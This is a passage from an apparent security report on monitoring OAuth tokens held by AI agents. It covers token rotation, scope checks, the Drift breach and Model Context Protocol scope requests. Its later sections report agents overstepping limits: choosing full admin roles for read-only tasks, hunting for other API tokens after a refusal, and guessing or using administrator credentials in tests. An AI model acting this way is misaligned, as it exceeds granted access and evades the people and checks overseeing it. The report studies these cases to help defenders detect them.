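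Many providers reduce false alarms with a grace period, during which the server still accepts the old refresh token. Lucid's *Avoiding false positives in OAuth 2.0 refresh token theft detection* (2023) recommends at most about 60 seconds. If the gap between a thief's use of a token and the agent's is equally likely to be any length up to an hour, a 60-second grace period would miss about 1.7 percent of these thefts, and a 30-second one about 0.8 percent. That seems a small loss of detection in exchange for letting workers renew at the same time.

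The tokens a server returns during the grace period may matter more than the period's length. Lucid recommends returning the same new tokens both times, and WorkOS's *Session resilience* describes a 30-second window that works this way. If a thief and the agent both renew in that window, they get the same R2, so a later renewal can still expose the theft. In Ory's *graceful token refresh*, each use of the old token produces a separate set of tokens. The thief and the agent could then each hold a valid set, and neither would need to present an old token again. Ory does let the operator limit the number of uses, and revoking the employee's consent still ends all the sets. WSO2's *refresh tokens* describes closing the window as soon as the client uses its new refresh token.

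Auth0 suspends reuse detection during the grace period, or reuse interval, which is off by default. Its configuration example sets the interval to three seconds, but Auth0's *Difference between Refresh Token Reuse Interval and Token Generated in Future Leeway* gives a maximum of 30 days, as long as the token's default lifetime. A customer who chose the maximum to silence the alerts would lose most of the protection.

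Short windows help little with background jobs. In a 2020 discussion on the IETF's OAuth mailing list, *Implementation questions around refresh token rotation*, a participant pointed out that such a job may ignore a failed renewal and try again only hours later. A window long enough to cover that delay would also cover most thefts. It seems better to fix the agent so that one process handles renewals for all the workers or each worker has its own grant. Separate grants also show which worker made each renewal.

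### Tokens tied to one sender

Before renewing a sender-constrained token, the server checks for proof that the agent holds a particular secret, usually a private key. Lodderstedt and colleagues name two methods: mutual TLS, which uses a certificate on the encrypted connection, and Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which the agent signs a small proof for each request.

A thief who has copied only R1 can't renew it, whether or not the agent has renewed first. The server also has much better evidence about which request comes from the agent, so it can refuse the one that lacks a valid proof and keep the agent's token valid, whereas rotation makes the employee authorize the agent again. Parallel workers on one machine can share the key without triggering a reuse alarm, provided the server doesn't also rotate the token.

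A failed proof of key possession is a more useful alert than a reused token, though a bad deployment could also cause one, for example by moving the agent to a new machine without its key. An intruder who controls the agent's machine may be able to use the key there, and those renewals would look normal. The access token needs the same protection, which Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend but don't require.

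### The scope rule at renewal

Rotation doesn't test whether the agent's permissions have grown, but the renewal log can, because a renewal may not go beyond the scope that the owner originally granted. If the client leaves the scope out of its request, Hardt has the server treat it as a request for the original scope. Any new refresh token must have the same scope as the one it replaces. This invented log shows how to check the rule:

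```text
time     event      scope returned
09:00    consent    sales.read  sales.comment
10:00    renewal    sales.read
11:00    renewal    sales.read  sales.comment
12:00    renewal    sales.read  sales.export
```

The team checks that each renewal contains only permissions from the original consent. The 10:00 renewal passes because it is narrower than the consent. The 11:00 renewal is wider than the one before it, but it also passes because the employee granted both permissions at 9:00. The 12:00 renewal fails because it includes `sales.export`, which she never granted.

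An alert that compared each renewal with the previous one would have gone off at 11:00 for no reason. Servers differ in how they treat scope after a narrower renewal. In a 2024 thread on the IETF list, *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior*, Sachin Mamoru quoted documentation from Curity, a maker of authorization servers, in which a narrower renewal also narrows the tokens that later renewals return. A reply noted that the client could apparently still raise the scope back to the original. It is therefore safer to compare each renewal with the original consent.

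The check requires an identifier for the grant. If the employee approved exports at 11:30, the agent would have received a new grant, and the 12:00 entry might be a proper renewal of that grant. The check also requires the scope that the server granted. Hardt allows the server to omit the scope from its reply when it matches the request, so a log that only copies the messages may be missing the scope in some entries.

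A server that follows the standard refuses a renewal request for extra scope. A renewal that grants extra scope therefore suggests a fault or an unauthorized change at the server, and the team should investigate the server as well as the agent. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a renewal returned administrator rights. The rule covers only the names of permissions, so if an administrator changes `sales.read` to also open the payroll table, every later renewal will still pass the check.

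### Stale access and normal expiry

Renewal records can also reveal access that should have ended. Four patterns are easy to confuse if the team looks only at totals:

| Pattern | Records at the authorization server | Likely explanation | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal expiry | Regular successes, then an `invalid_grant` and a new consent | The refresh token reached the end of its set life | The date of the failure and the date of consent |
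| Retries after revocation | `invalid_grant` over and over for one revoked token | A forgotten job doesn't stop when it gets an error | The source of the attempts and the agent's usual machine |
| Renewal after the task | Successes that continue when the work is done | A process is still running, or somebody else has the token | The renewal times and the end of the task |
| Dormant token in use | No renewals for weeks, then a success | A scheduled run began, or somebody used an old copy | The renewal time and the agent's schedule |

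A forgotten job that retries every five minutes produces 288 refusals a day, which looks alarming on a chart even though the job has no access. A renewal after the task has ended produces a working token and no refusal. The authorization server usually can't detect this by itself because its log doesn't record when the task finished. The team has to match renewals to tasks, using the task identifier where there is one.

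If the team revokes the refresh token as soon as the task ends, any leftover process that tries to renew its access will be refused, which makes it much easier to find. A thief's attempt to renew would fail too. Lodderstedt and colleagues let servers revoke refresh tokens after events such as a password change or a logout, but don't require it. So an employee who changes her password after a phishing attack may leave her agent's refresh token valid, along with any stolen copy of it.

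"Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security" recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period of inactivity, and lets the server choose how long. A thirty-day limit would prevent anybody from using a token that had been dormant for sixty days, but it would also lock out a sales agent that runs once a quarter. With a limit long enough for that agent, its token could be dormant for almost three months and still work. Rotation would also be slow to reveal a theft, because the server detects it only after the thief and the agent have both used the same token, and the agent won't use it until the next quarter. For such an agent, it may be simpler to end the grant after each run and have an employee authorize the next one.

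The number of renewals is hard to interpret without knowing how long the access tokens last. An agent that works for eight hours and renews only at expiry makes 95 renewals with five-minute tokens, 7 with one-hour tokens and none with 24-hour tokens. If an administrator shortens the lifetime from an hour to five minutes, the count will jump even though the agent is doing the same work. The server should therefore log the lifetime of each token it issues. Hardt recommends, but does not require, that the server also send this value to the client in the `expires_in` field.

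A better measure is the number of observed renewals divided by the number expected from the token's lifetime. A ratio near one is normal for a single process. A ratio of two could mean a second process, a second holder, or a program that renews halfway through each token's life. A low count doesn't rule out stale access, since a 24-hour token can be stale for most of a day without being renewed.

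### Carrying a revocation to other services

Access tokens that have already been issued may keep working at other services after the refresh token is revoked. In 2025, the OpenID Foundation published final versions of two specifications for this problem. The Shared Signals Framework delivers messages about security events between systems, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the kinds of event (Tulshibagwale, 2025, *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*). Tulshibagwale is a co-author of CAEP.

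Suppose the employee disconnects the sales agent at 14:00, ten minutes after it received a one-hour access token. Without a signal, a sales service that validates tokens by itself will accept that token until 14:50. With CAEP, the authorization server can send a `session-revoked` event that identifies the session. The sales service must then find and refuse that session's access tokens. If the event names only the employee, the service may end her own session too. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) allows a more exact subject that combines, for example, a user, a session and an organisation. It also defines a `token-claims-change` event for reporting a new value in a token field, such as the user's role.

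CAEP covers "human or robotic users", but it has no event specifically for a revoked refresh token. An earlier draft, *OAuth Event Types 1.0* (Scurtescu, Backman and colleagues, 2018), defined a `token-revoked` event with optional reasons, including inactivity and revocation by the user. These reasons would help an analyst tell a routine expiry from an employee's decision to disconnect the agent. With CAEP, the two companies have to agree on how to represent the revocation, perhaps as the end of a session with a written reason.

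Some delay remains even when both companies support the events. The server needs time to create and deliver the message, and the receiving service needs time to act on it. CAEP messages carry the time they were issued and can also carry the time of the event, which lets the receiver calculate the delay between the two. In one of Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's examples, that delay is 168 seconds. This is only a sample message, but an agent that reads 3,000 records in fifteen minutes would read 560 in that time. Delivery can add more delay, depending on whether events are pushed to the service or the service polls for them, two options shown in slides from the FOSDEM software conference. A service that polls every five minutes may wait almost five minutes for each event.

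Support for the standard doesn't guarantee that a particular revocation will reach the service. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers session revocations, credential changes and device compliance changes, but a product can meet the profile without supporting all three. A buyer should ask specifically for `session-revoked` support, then test it by revoking a harmless agent's access and timing how long the service keeps accepting its token.

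The IETF's draft *Global Token Revocation* (2026) describes a single request that a security tool can send to an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens. This would be useful after an employee's credentials are stolen, though it would presumably also stop every agent that works under her account.

These signals can't start until a person or rule decides to revoke access. In the case where the thief renewed first, the server had no reason to revoke anything until the agent presented R1 at 10:00. By then the thief had been using the sales service for 45 minutes, and an immediate signal would have prevented only the remaining 15.

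## The Drift breach and stolen tokens that were never refused

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites so visitors can contact them. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales and support records, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. In August 2025 somebody used stolen copies of those tokens to take data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The tokens were all the intruder needed, and the chat agent itself did nothing unusual. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, so the number of confirmed thefts may be lower.

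### How the theft unfolded

The intrusion started well before August. Salesloft, which owns Drift, hired Google's incident response firm Mandiant to investigate, and Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises Mandiant's findings. The later dates come mainly from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), and from Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that was one of the affected customers.

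| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder gets into Salesloft's GitHub account and downloads code |
| Some time afterwards | The intruder reaches Drift's cloud systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and takes customers' OAuth tokens |
| 8 August | Earliest known theft from a customer's Salesforce account |
| 9 August | The intruder uses tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
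| 12 to 17 August | The intruder explores Cloudflare's Salesforce account and copies its support cases |
| 18 August | Latest known theft |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 26 August | Google publishes its report |
| 28 August | Google confirms the email thefts and advises customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised |

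The revocation came two days after the latest known theft, so it may have prevented further use of the tokens, but it didn't help companies that had already lost their data. In its notice that day, Salesloft said it had "detected a security issue" but didn't specify the issue. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without mentioning the stolen tokens. An administrator could reasonably have followed the instructions without checking any logs.

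Larsen and colleagues think the intruder mainly wanted more credentials. After copying the data, the intruder searched it for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The data stolen from Cloudflare was the text of support cases, including customers' contact details and anything they had pasted into a message. Cloudflare searched the same text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them. If the intruder had used one before it was replaced, the requests would have been logged as ordinary successes because the token was still valid.

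### What a count of refusals would have shown

Only one of the 21 events in Cloudflare's published timeline is a failure. On 9 August the intruder tested whether a Cloudflare API token worked and received a 404 (not found) response. That token was not the Drift credential, and Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from. A monitor that counted only 401 and 403 responses would have missed this failure.

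Three days later the intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the credential for the Drift connection. Cloudflare reports no refusal from then until the intruder left on 17 August. The token was genuine, so Salesforce had no reason to return a 401. The reports don't list Drift's permissions, but the requests must have been within the access Cloudflare had granted, because Salesforce answered them and Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in its core platform that would otherwise explain the answers.

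Consent records would have been no more useful. When an attacker tricks an employee into authorizing a malicious application, the attack creates new events. SC Media's *OAuth token abuse* lists the ones Microsoft's system records, such as "Consent to application". But Drift's customers had authorized a real product they wanted to use, so the last relevant consent in a customer's log was valid and might have been months old.

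### The records that did reveal it

The signs of the intruder were in the successful requests: where they came from, which software sent them, what they queried and how much data they returned. Cloudflare's timestamps show when a check on each of these could first have raised an alert. The lead times below are measured to the start of the main export at 11:11:56 on 17 August.

| Record | First sign at Cloudflare | Lead time | A plausible innocent cause |
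|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | A login on 12 August from an address that isn't Drift's | 109 hours | Drift has added a server |
| Query type | A request one second later for a list of every kind of record | 109 hours | A new version of Drift checks what is available |
| Volume | A broad query of support cases on 13 August | 88 hours | Drift is rebuilding its copy of the data |
| Bulk export | A job that copied the cases in 3 minutes 22 seconds | None | Somebody has ordered a backup |
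| Deleted job | The deletion of that job 24 seconds after it finished | None | The software tidies up after itself |

The source address was the clearest sign of the intrusion. Clari/Salesloft told integration partners that Drift's traffic should come only from a published set of addresses, and that a successful connection from any other address was suspect. In the attack on Cloudflare, the intruder used an AWS address for the first four days and switched to one at the hosting company DigitalOcean for the export. Google's list of 20 addresses from the whole campaign contains those two and 18 exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic starts and that a sales chat product has no obvious reason to use.

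**Client software.** Google lists four user agent strings from the campaign. One, "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", looks unusual enough to search for by name. Another belongs to `python-requests`, a library that many ordinary programs use, so it suggests an intrusion only if Drift's own software never sends it. Cloudflare lists the strings but doesn't match them to individual logins, so the table has no row for them. An intruder can also change the string, because the client sets it.

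Over two days the intruder listed the available records, examined the structure of the support cases, counted accounts, contacts and users, and looked up how many requests the system allowed. Although each query is harmless alone, together they look like somebody exploring an unfamiliar system, which an integration that has been running for months shouldn't need to do. Larsen and colleagues recommend checking the Salesforce events that log each query, and the activity of the "Drift connection user", the account Drift used. This search was much easier because Drift had its own account.

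Drift's connection to Salesforce probably made much the same calls every day. A check for unusual calls would be weaker for an agent that writes its own queries, because its calls change with the task. Checking the address that calls come from doesn't have this problem, because a new task doesn't normally move the agent to another company's server.

The export was the most damaging event but one of the last, and it finished before most people could have read an alert. A limit on export volume would therefore have had to block the job or hold it for approval. The query on 13 August was a better opportunity to detect the intruder by volume. Cloudflare describes the response to that query as one of the earlier and larger ones but doesn't give the number of records, so we can't tell whether a sensible threshold would have caught it. The system's own request limits would have made a poor threshold,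 because the intruder had looked them up.

**Deleted jobs.** In Cloudflare's account, the deletion hid the main evidence of the export, and investigators had to reconstruct the export from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues also found that the deletions had not affected the logs. A team that checked only the list of current jobs would have found no sign of the export. A deletion can itself be useful evidence, particularly if the integration has never deleted a job before, but by then the data has already been taken.

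A company may also have trouble getting these records. Larsen and colleagues told customers to open a support case with Salesforce to obtain the intruder's exact queries, which suggests that some customers could not get them on their own. Cloudflare says that logs of traffic between two outside companies can be difficult to capture. Its own investigation timed events to the second, but it began after the notice of 23 August, which came six days after the export.

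Even a slow alert could have helped. If a monitor had detected the first strange address but taken 48 hours to report it, the longest delay Microsoft gives for its offline detections, the alert would have reached Cloudflare at 22:14 on 14 August. That would have been too late for the previous day's queries but 61 hours before the main export.

### Whether tighter controls would have changed the outcome

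Refresh token rotation would have helped only if the intruder renewed the stolen tokens. In that case, because Drift runs all day, its own next renewal would probably have exposed the theft within hours, before the export. But the intruder had taken the tokens from Drift's own systems and, if they still had access, might have been able to take the replacements too. Drift was also probably a confidential client, so the OAuth security guidance would not have required rotation.

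Cloudflare's response included replacing the secrets of its outside services every week. The intruder first logged in 109 hours before the export. A week has 168 hours, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65 percent chance of falling between the login and the export. This again assumes that the intruder could not take the new secret from Drift.

Narrower access would have limited the loss whatever the intruder did next. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce, which it says greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Its subsidiary Secureworks had shut down Drift and all its connections in April, four months before the thefts. Drift had no access in either case, so these examples don't show how much narrower access would have helped a company that needed the connection. If Drift only had to create support cases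 at Cloudflare, removing its permission to read old ones would have protected them. The query of 13 August would also have been refused, and a refusal counter would have recorded it. If Drift did need to read cases, the company would have had to limit which ones, or how many at a time.

Address restrictions look the most promising of the three. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's credentials only from Drift's published addresses, it would have refused every login in Cloudflare's timeline, starting with the one on 12 August. The list would have had to be exact, because Drift and the intruder's first address were both on AWS, and a rule that allowed all of AWS would have let the intruder in. An intruder who sent the requests from inside Drift's own systems would also have passed the check, though there is no sign in the logs that this happened at Cloudflare.

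A list of permitted addresses is also more durable than a list of known bad ones. Microsoft warned in November 2026 that attackers can and do vary their addresses and user agent strings, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Changing address gets an attacker past a list of bad addresses, but not past a list of permitted ones unless the new address is on it.

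### Vercel and Composio in 2026

Two breaches the following year also began with companies that held access on behalf of others. In April 2026 the web hosting company Vercel (2026) disclosed an intrusion that it traced to Context.ai, a small AI tool that a Vercel employee used. The intruder took over the employee's Google Workspace account, then reached Vercel's systems and read customers' environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep passwords and keys. According to The Hacker News (2026), Context.ai said that the intruder appeared to have used a compromised OAuth token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, and that Vercel was not its customer. A list of the OAuth applications that Vercel's employees had authorized would therefore have included the tool, though a list of Vercel's suppliers might not have.

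Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's OAuth application so that other companies could search for it. The identifier is a useful indicator because it stays the same when the intruder moves to a new address. But it can only show who was exposed, because legitimate use of the application carries the same identifier.

To find out whose data the intruder had read, Vercel reviewed requests to its network and its records of successful environment variable reads, which a log of only failures would not have included. The wider review found a small number of additional victims, as well as a few accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to the April incident.

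Composio (2026), whose platform connects AI agents to other services, reports a breach in May. It lists 5,001 leaked GitHub connections and a few dozen others. The intruder probably also reached a cache holding 5,241 of Composio's API keys. Composio says the intruder tried many combinations of attacks before one worked, so there were probably many failures, but they would have appeared in Composio's logs. A customer could see only what happened at GitHub, where a valid token would have worked the first time. Hyperagent, one such customer, learned from Composio late on 21 May that the breach affected some of its users' GitHub tokens, according to its *Composio Security Incident* (2026).

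In its response, Composio warns that deleting a connection in its product doesn't guarantee that the token has stopped working at the other service. For under 5 percent of connections, Composio could not revoke the token. Google, for example, refuses to revoke some tokens that a company's administrator approved, and those tokens remain valid. A team that sees "connection deleted" in the log still has to check with the service that accepts the token whether it still works.

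The response also produced refusals. Composio restricted existing API keys to the addresses each customer had used in the two weeks before the incident. Customers who were on a VPN, or whose network address had changed, then got a 403 even though their key was valid. A count of refusals may have shown nothing during the theft, and would have risen sharply after the defenders stepped in.

### Leaked application secrets and the failures around them

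On 5 November 2026 Microsoft published findings on attackers who use AI agents to search public code for secrets that developers left there by mistake. The attackers then sign in as the application that owns the secret, with no person involved in the login. According to the summary in Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), they had taken stored passwords, storage keys and keys for AI services from Microsoft cloud customers since August. ARTEX is an open-source program that uses AI agents to run security tests, and attackers have adopted it.

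In one case, an agent found a leaked secret on GitHub, signed in to Entra and began taking data from a store of secrets within five minutes of starting its search. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes this was a single observed case, not an average. Press accounts disagree about the tool. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) attributes the case to ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

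This log did contain failures, but they had nothing to do with permission. According to Help Net Security, a batch of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, and about 28 seconds later the agent succeeded with the right version, using the same secrets. A count of failed authorizations would have missed these errors, and a count of all errors would have mixed them with those of every developer who made the same mistake that day. The quick success is more informative than the errors because it suggests that whoever held the secrets was correcting mistakes at machine speed, though a legitimate agent would do that too.

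The case also shows how little time there can be to detect an attack before data is taken. At Cloudflare, an alert that took two days would still have come before the main export. In this case, even Microsoft's real-time detections, which take 5 to 10 minutes to reach the reports, might not have appeared before the data started to leave. Limits on what the application could read, or on where it could sign in from, would have applied from the start.

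Failed logins can also draw attention to the wrong attack. In October 2026 Microsoft described two operations by a group it calls Storm-0940. In the first, it guessed passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations, causing more than 151,000 failed logins. Microsoft saw no successful login and no token issued as a result, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). In the second, the group used stolen credentials for backup applications from the software company ConnectWise. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes with four of those credentials. A team that ranked its alerts by failed logins would have put the first operation above the second.

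The ConnectWise credentials did not work everywhere. The security firm Huntress found sign-in activity from the attacker's address at almost 1,000 organisations, and successful sign-ins at more than 300 of them. Someone who could see all the organisations, as Microsoft can, would have had several hundred failures to notice, while an organisation where the credential worked on the first attempt would have had none.

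## Requests for wider scope in the Model Context Protocol

An agent doing ordinary work may need more access than it started with, whereas a thief with a stolen token usually gets whatever access its owner already had. The agent can now request more access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The provider of a tool runs an MCP server, and the agent's software includes an MCP client that calls it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, and the directory for Anthropic's Claude models lists over 950 servers.

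Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version released on 28 July, contains the current access rules, which build on OAuth 2.1. The MCP server is the resource server and may accept only tokens issued for it, so an agent that uses ten MCP servers needs a token for each. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the rules cover only servers the client reaches over HTTP. A server that runs as a local program should take its credentials from the settings on that machine, so an agent using one produces none of the scope requests described here.

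### From refusal to retry

Suppose the employee asks the sales agent to summarise Q3 sales and post the summary as a comment on the team's sales page. The agent has only `sales.read`. It gets the extra permission like this:

1. The agent calls the tool for posting comments, and the client presents its token.
2. The sales server refuses the call and names the scope it needs.
3. The client adds that scope to the ones it requested before and sends the authorization server a new request.
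4. The authorization server asks the employee, or applies a policy that somebody set earlier.
5. If the answer is yes, the client receives a new token and repeats the call.

The refusal in step 2 is the `insufficient_scope` error from OAuth, with the missing permission spelled out:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="sales.comment",
    error_description="Comment permission required"
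```

When the server refuses a request, it should list every scope the operation needs. If it listed only one per refusal, the employee might face three consent screens for one comment.

A test described in Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* shows why step 3 matters. After each refusal, an example client from MCP's own software kit requested only the scope that the server had just named. It gained write permission but lost read permission, then the reverse, and the browser kept opening for new consent. In the July version, clients are supposed to combine the old and new scopes. A team with older clients may still see this loop in its logs. It is easy to recognise because the requested scope alternates between two values.

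The client may retry the call with its new authorization "no more than a few times", after which it should treat the refusal as permanent. It should also track its attempts for each combination of resource and operation. The specification doesn't define "a few", so two compliant clients can make quite different numbers of attempts. A client acting for a user should attempt the step-up, while one acting on its own behalf may attempt it or give up.

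The sales server logs the refusal, and the authorization server logs the request and its answer. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends recording the scope requested and the part granted, with an identifier that links the records. Some products don't follow the standard sequence. A developer's forum post, *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, quotes OpenAI documentation that puts the scope error inside the tool's result, so a count of 403 responses could miss it. A bug report for the coding tool Cursor, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), describes a user having to log out and consent again, which might look like a new connection in the log.

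### Why asking for more is often correct

In MCP, a well-behaved agent should often request more permission, even though such a request looks like the beginning of an attack. An agent works out its steps during the run, so a person often has to delegate authority before the plan is complete, as Zhou and Zhang point out. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, makes a similar point about long tasks that cross several systems.

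The security guidance therefore recommends starting with a small set of low-risk permissions and adding more as the agent needs them. A client should first request the scopes that the server named in its first refusal. If the server named none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the minimum for basic use, but some developers publish every scope the server offers. The client then requests them all at the start, and the server may never refuse the agent for lacking a scope.

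To see how the first grant affects the counts, suppose the agent does 100 runs and needs a new authorization for each. Every run uses `sales.read`, 40 use `sales.comment`, 10 use `sales.edit` and 2 use `sales.export`. Each added scope takes one refusal and one request, and the employee accepts every request.

| First grant | Consent prompts | Scope refusals | Permissions granted | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
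| All four scopes | 100 | 0 | 400 | 38% |
| Read and comment | 112 | 12 | 212 | 72% |
| Read only | 152 | 52 | 152 | 100% |

For the same work, the read-only start produces 52 refusals and 52 more prompts than the broad start. The broad start leaves no refusals in the log, but 98 of its 100 runs could have exported the sales records even though they didn't need to.

### Scope requested, granted and used

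The rule for combining scopes gives the team an exact test of what the client asked for. The request should contain only what the client requested earlier and what the server has just named:

```text
excess = requested − (requested earlier ∪ named in the refusal)
```

Suppose an agent has `sales.read`, the server refuses a call because it requires `sales.comment`, and the client then requests both scopes plus `sales.export`. The excess is `sales.export`, which no tool call had needed. The client software usually assembles the scope request, while the model only chooses the tool, so the client is the first place to look. If every agent using that client requests the same excess scope, the client is probably designed to ask for too much. If only one agent does, somebody may have altered its software or may be using its credentials by hand.

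The granted scope can be narrower than the requested scope because the employee or a policy can refuse part of the request. The team can remove a granted permission that has gone unused for weeks. To measure use, the sales server has to log the scope that each operation needed as well as the scope in the token. MCP servers must treat a broad scope as covering the narrower ones it implies, so if the server logged only the token's scope, an agent with `sales.admin` that only reads records would appear to need its administrator rights.

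The time between grant and use also matters. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database with a permission its user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and its scope is sufficient, so the server has no scope-related reason to refuse. Step-up in MCP establishes that the agent has permission, not that the person is still there, and MCP has no standard way for a server to ask for a fresh login. WorkOS sells a product that addresses this gap, but the gap follows from the specification itself. It makes sense to log each use of a dangerous permission along with when and how the person approved it.

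### Whether the request fits the task

A request can pass all of these checks and still be unrelated to the agent's task. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes each widening of scope as a separate, auditable event, but warns that a valid grant doesn't show that the agent should have asked for it. To judge that, the team needs to know the task as well as the requested scope.

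*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a clear mismatch between an agent's task and the access it chose. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier checks its actions in place of a person. Someone at Anthropic asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing. The agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and the classifier stopped it.

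The same comparison applies here, although this was not an MCP scope request. The task required permission to read one kind of record, but the role covered the entire account. The agent may well have had the authority to assign that role, in which case the cloud service would have carried out the request and logged a success. Because the classifier acted first, the evidence would be in Claude Code's records. A team that watched only for refusals by the cloud service would have seen nothing in either case.

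The event just before a request can also help a monitor judge it. In one case from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a small model had to enrol a student. It tried a standard enrolment tool, which failed because the service was temporarily unavailable. The model then turned to an administrative tool that ignores the normal enrolment rules, without trying the other standard tools. More permission doesn't fix an outage, so the sensible response was to wait or try another standard tool. In MCP, a step-up request should follow a refusal that names the missing scope, so one that follows a timeout or a server error deserves a closer look.

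In another case from the same work, the agent used a privileged tool as its first action. It already had access to the tool, so there was no request for wider scope to examine. A check on task fit therefore has to cover tool calls as well as scope requests.

### Repeated requests and small increases

A repeated request has a different meaning if the person refused the first one. If the employee declines the export permission and the agent asks for it again a minute later, she might accept only to make the prompt go away.

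Repeated requests can have innocent causes here too. Besides Soormally's loop, a client may not have recorded that she declined, which is why MCP's security guidance tells clients to store recent failures. The specification's wording could also cause repeats. One passage tells clients to add the new scope to those they previously "requested", and another to those previously "granted". A client that follows the first passage could ask again for the declined export permission when it only needs permission to comment. The server's refusal lists only the scope that the latest call needed, so it shows whether the client needed the export permission or was only repeating an earlier request.

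The number of repeated requests to allow is a matter of judgement. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software stops the agent and turns to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if no person is available. Those limits apply to the classifier's denials and are probably too high for requests repeated after a person has declined, where even a second request is worth recording as a separate event.

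Small increases are harder to catch because each one may look reasonable. Suppose the sales agent starts with one permission and gains another each week for six weeks, always for a real task and with the employee's approval. It now has seven permissions, but each weekly report would show an increase of only one. The check on renewals described earlier wouldn't help, because each step-up creates a new consent and later renewals stay within it. The team has to keep the first consent and compare the current scope with both that consent and what the current task uses.

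The number of permissions is also a poor measure of what they allow in combination. With `sales.read` on one server and permission to send mail on another, an agent can send the customer list to a stranger, and each request will look normal in its server's log. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of accumulation "capability creep" and formally defines it as a sequence of actions that are each authorized but whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope. A system that checks calls one at a time can't detect it. The team needs a list of combinations it considers dangerous and a record of each agent's permissions across all its servers.

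Permissions also tend to outlast the need for them. *MCP-38* (2026) describes servers that request more scopes for new features and keep them after the features are removed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. It found that 16 had settings that limit an agent's scope, but none had a principled way to both widen the scope and narrow it again. Permissions that expire limit this build-up even if nobody notices it. *MCP02:2025*, guidance from the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends them, with a fresh check for long or recurring tasks.

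### A switch to another credential

An agent that is refused access may also look for a different credential. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent met an authorization error partway through a task and, without asking for permission, began to search systematically through environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agent found or used one. It now designs auto mode to block such searches, because a token the agent finds may belong to a different task.

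If an agent searches for another token after a service refuses it, the search appears only in the log of the agent's run or of the machine it runs on. The service's log would show one error and then no further entries, much as if the agent had given up, unless the agent found a working token and used it. In that case, the next entry would be a successful request under another name.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) gives some idea of how often agents do this in a test. In one task, the agent's account lacked permission to delete an audit log. In 127 of 288 trials (44 percent), the agent tried again under an account name it had guessed, such as "admin", and the database refused every attempt. Such guesses are easy to find because the refusals are recorded under names the agent has no reason to use.

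Successful attempts to gain wider access were much rarer than failed ones and would have been harder to detect. In the main set of 4,032 trials with a restricted account, the agent came across an administrator's credential in 106 and used it in 24. The database had correctly refused the agent's own account, then accepted the credential because it was valid. Two small models, with about 9 billion and 12 billion parameters, accounted for all 24 cases, so the rate may not apply to the larger models that companies often use. A count of refusals would have consisted mostly of the guesses, which all failed, and would have left out the successful logins.

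An agent's actions after a refusal are more informative than the refusal itself. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) uses this distinction to classify agents' behaviour. It doesn't count a failed attempt to read a file as privilege escalation if the agent stops there. If the agent then tries for higher privileges or another account, the paper rates the attempt as medium severity, or high if it succeeds. A monitoring team could apply the same rule by checking what the agent does in the few minutes after each refusal.

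### One session from first refusal to alert

This invented log combines records from the two servers and the agent's run. The task is still to summarise Q3 sales and post the summary as a comment.

```text
time      source        event
14:00:05  auth server   consent for sales.read
14:06:10  sales server  403, needs sales.comment
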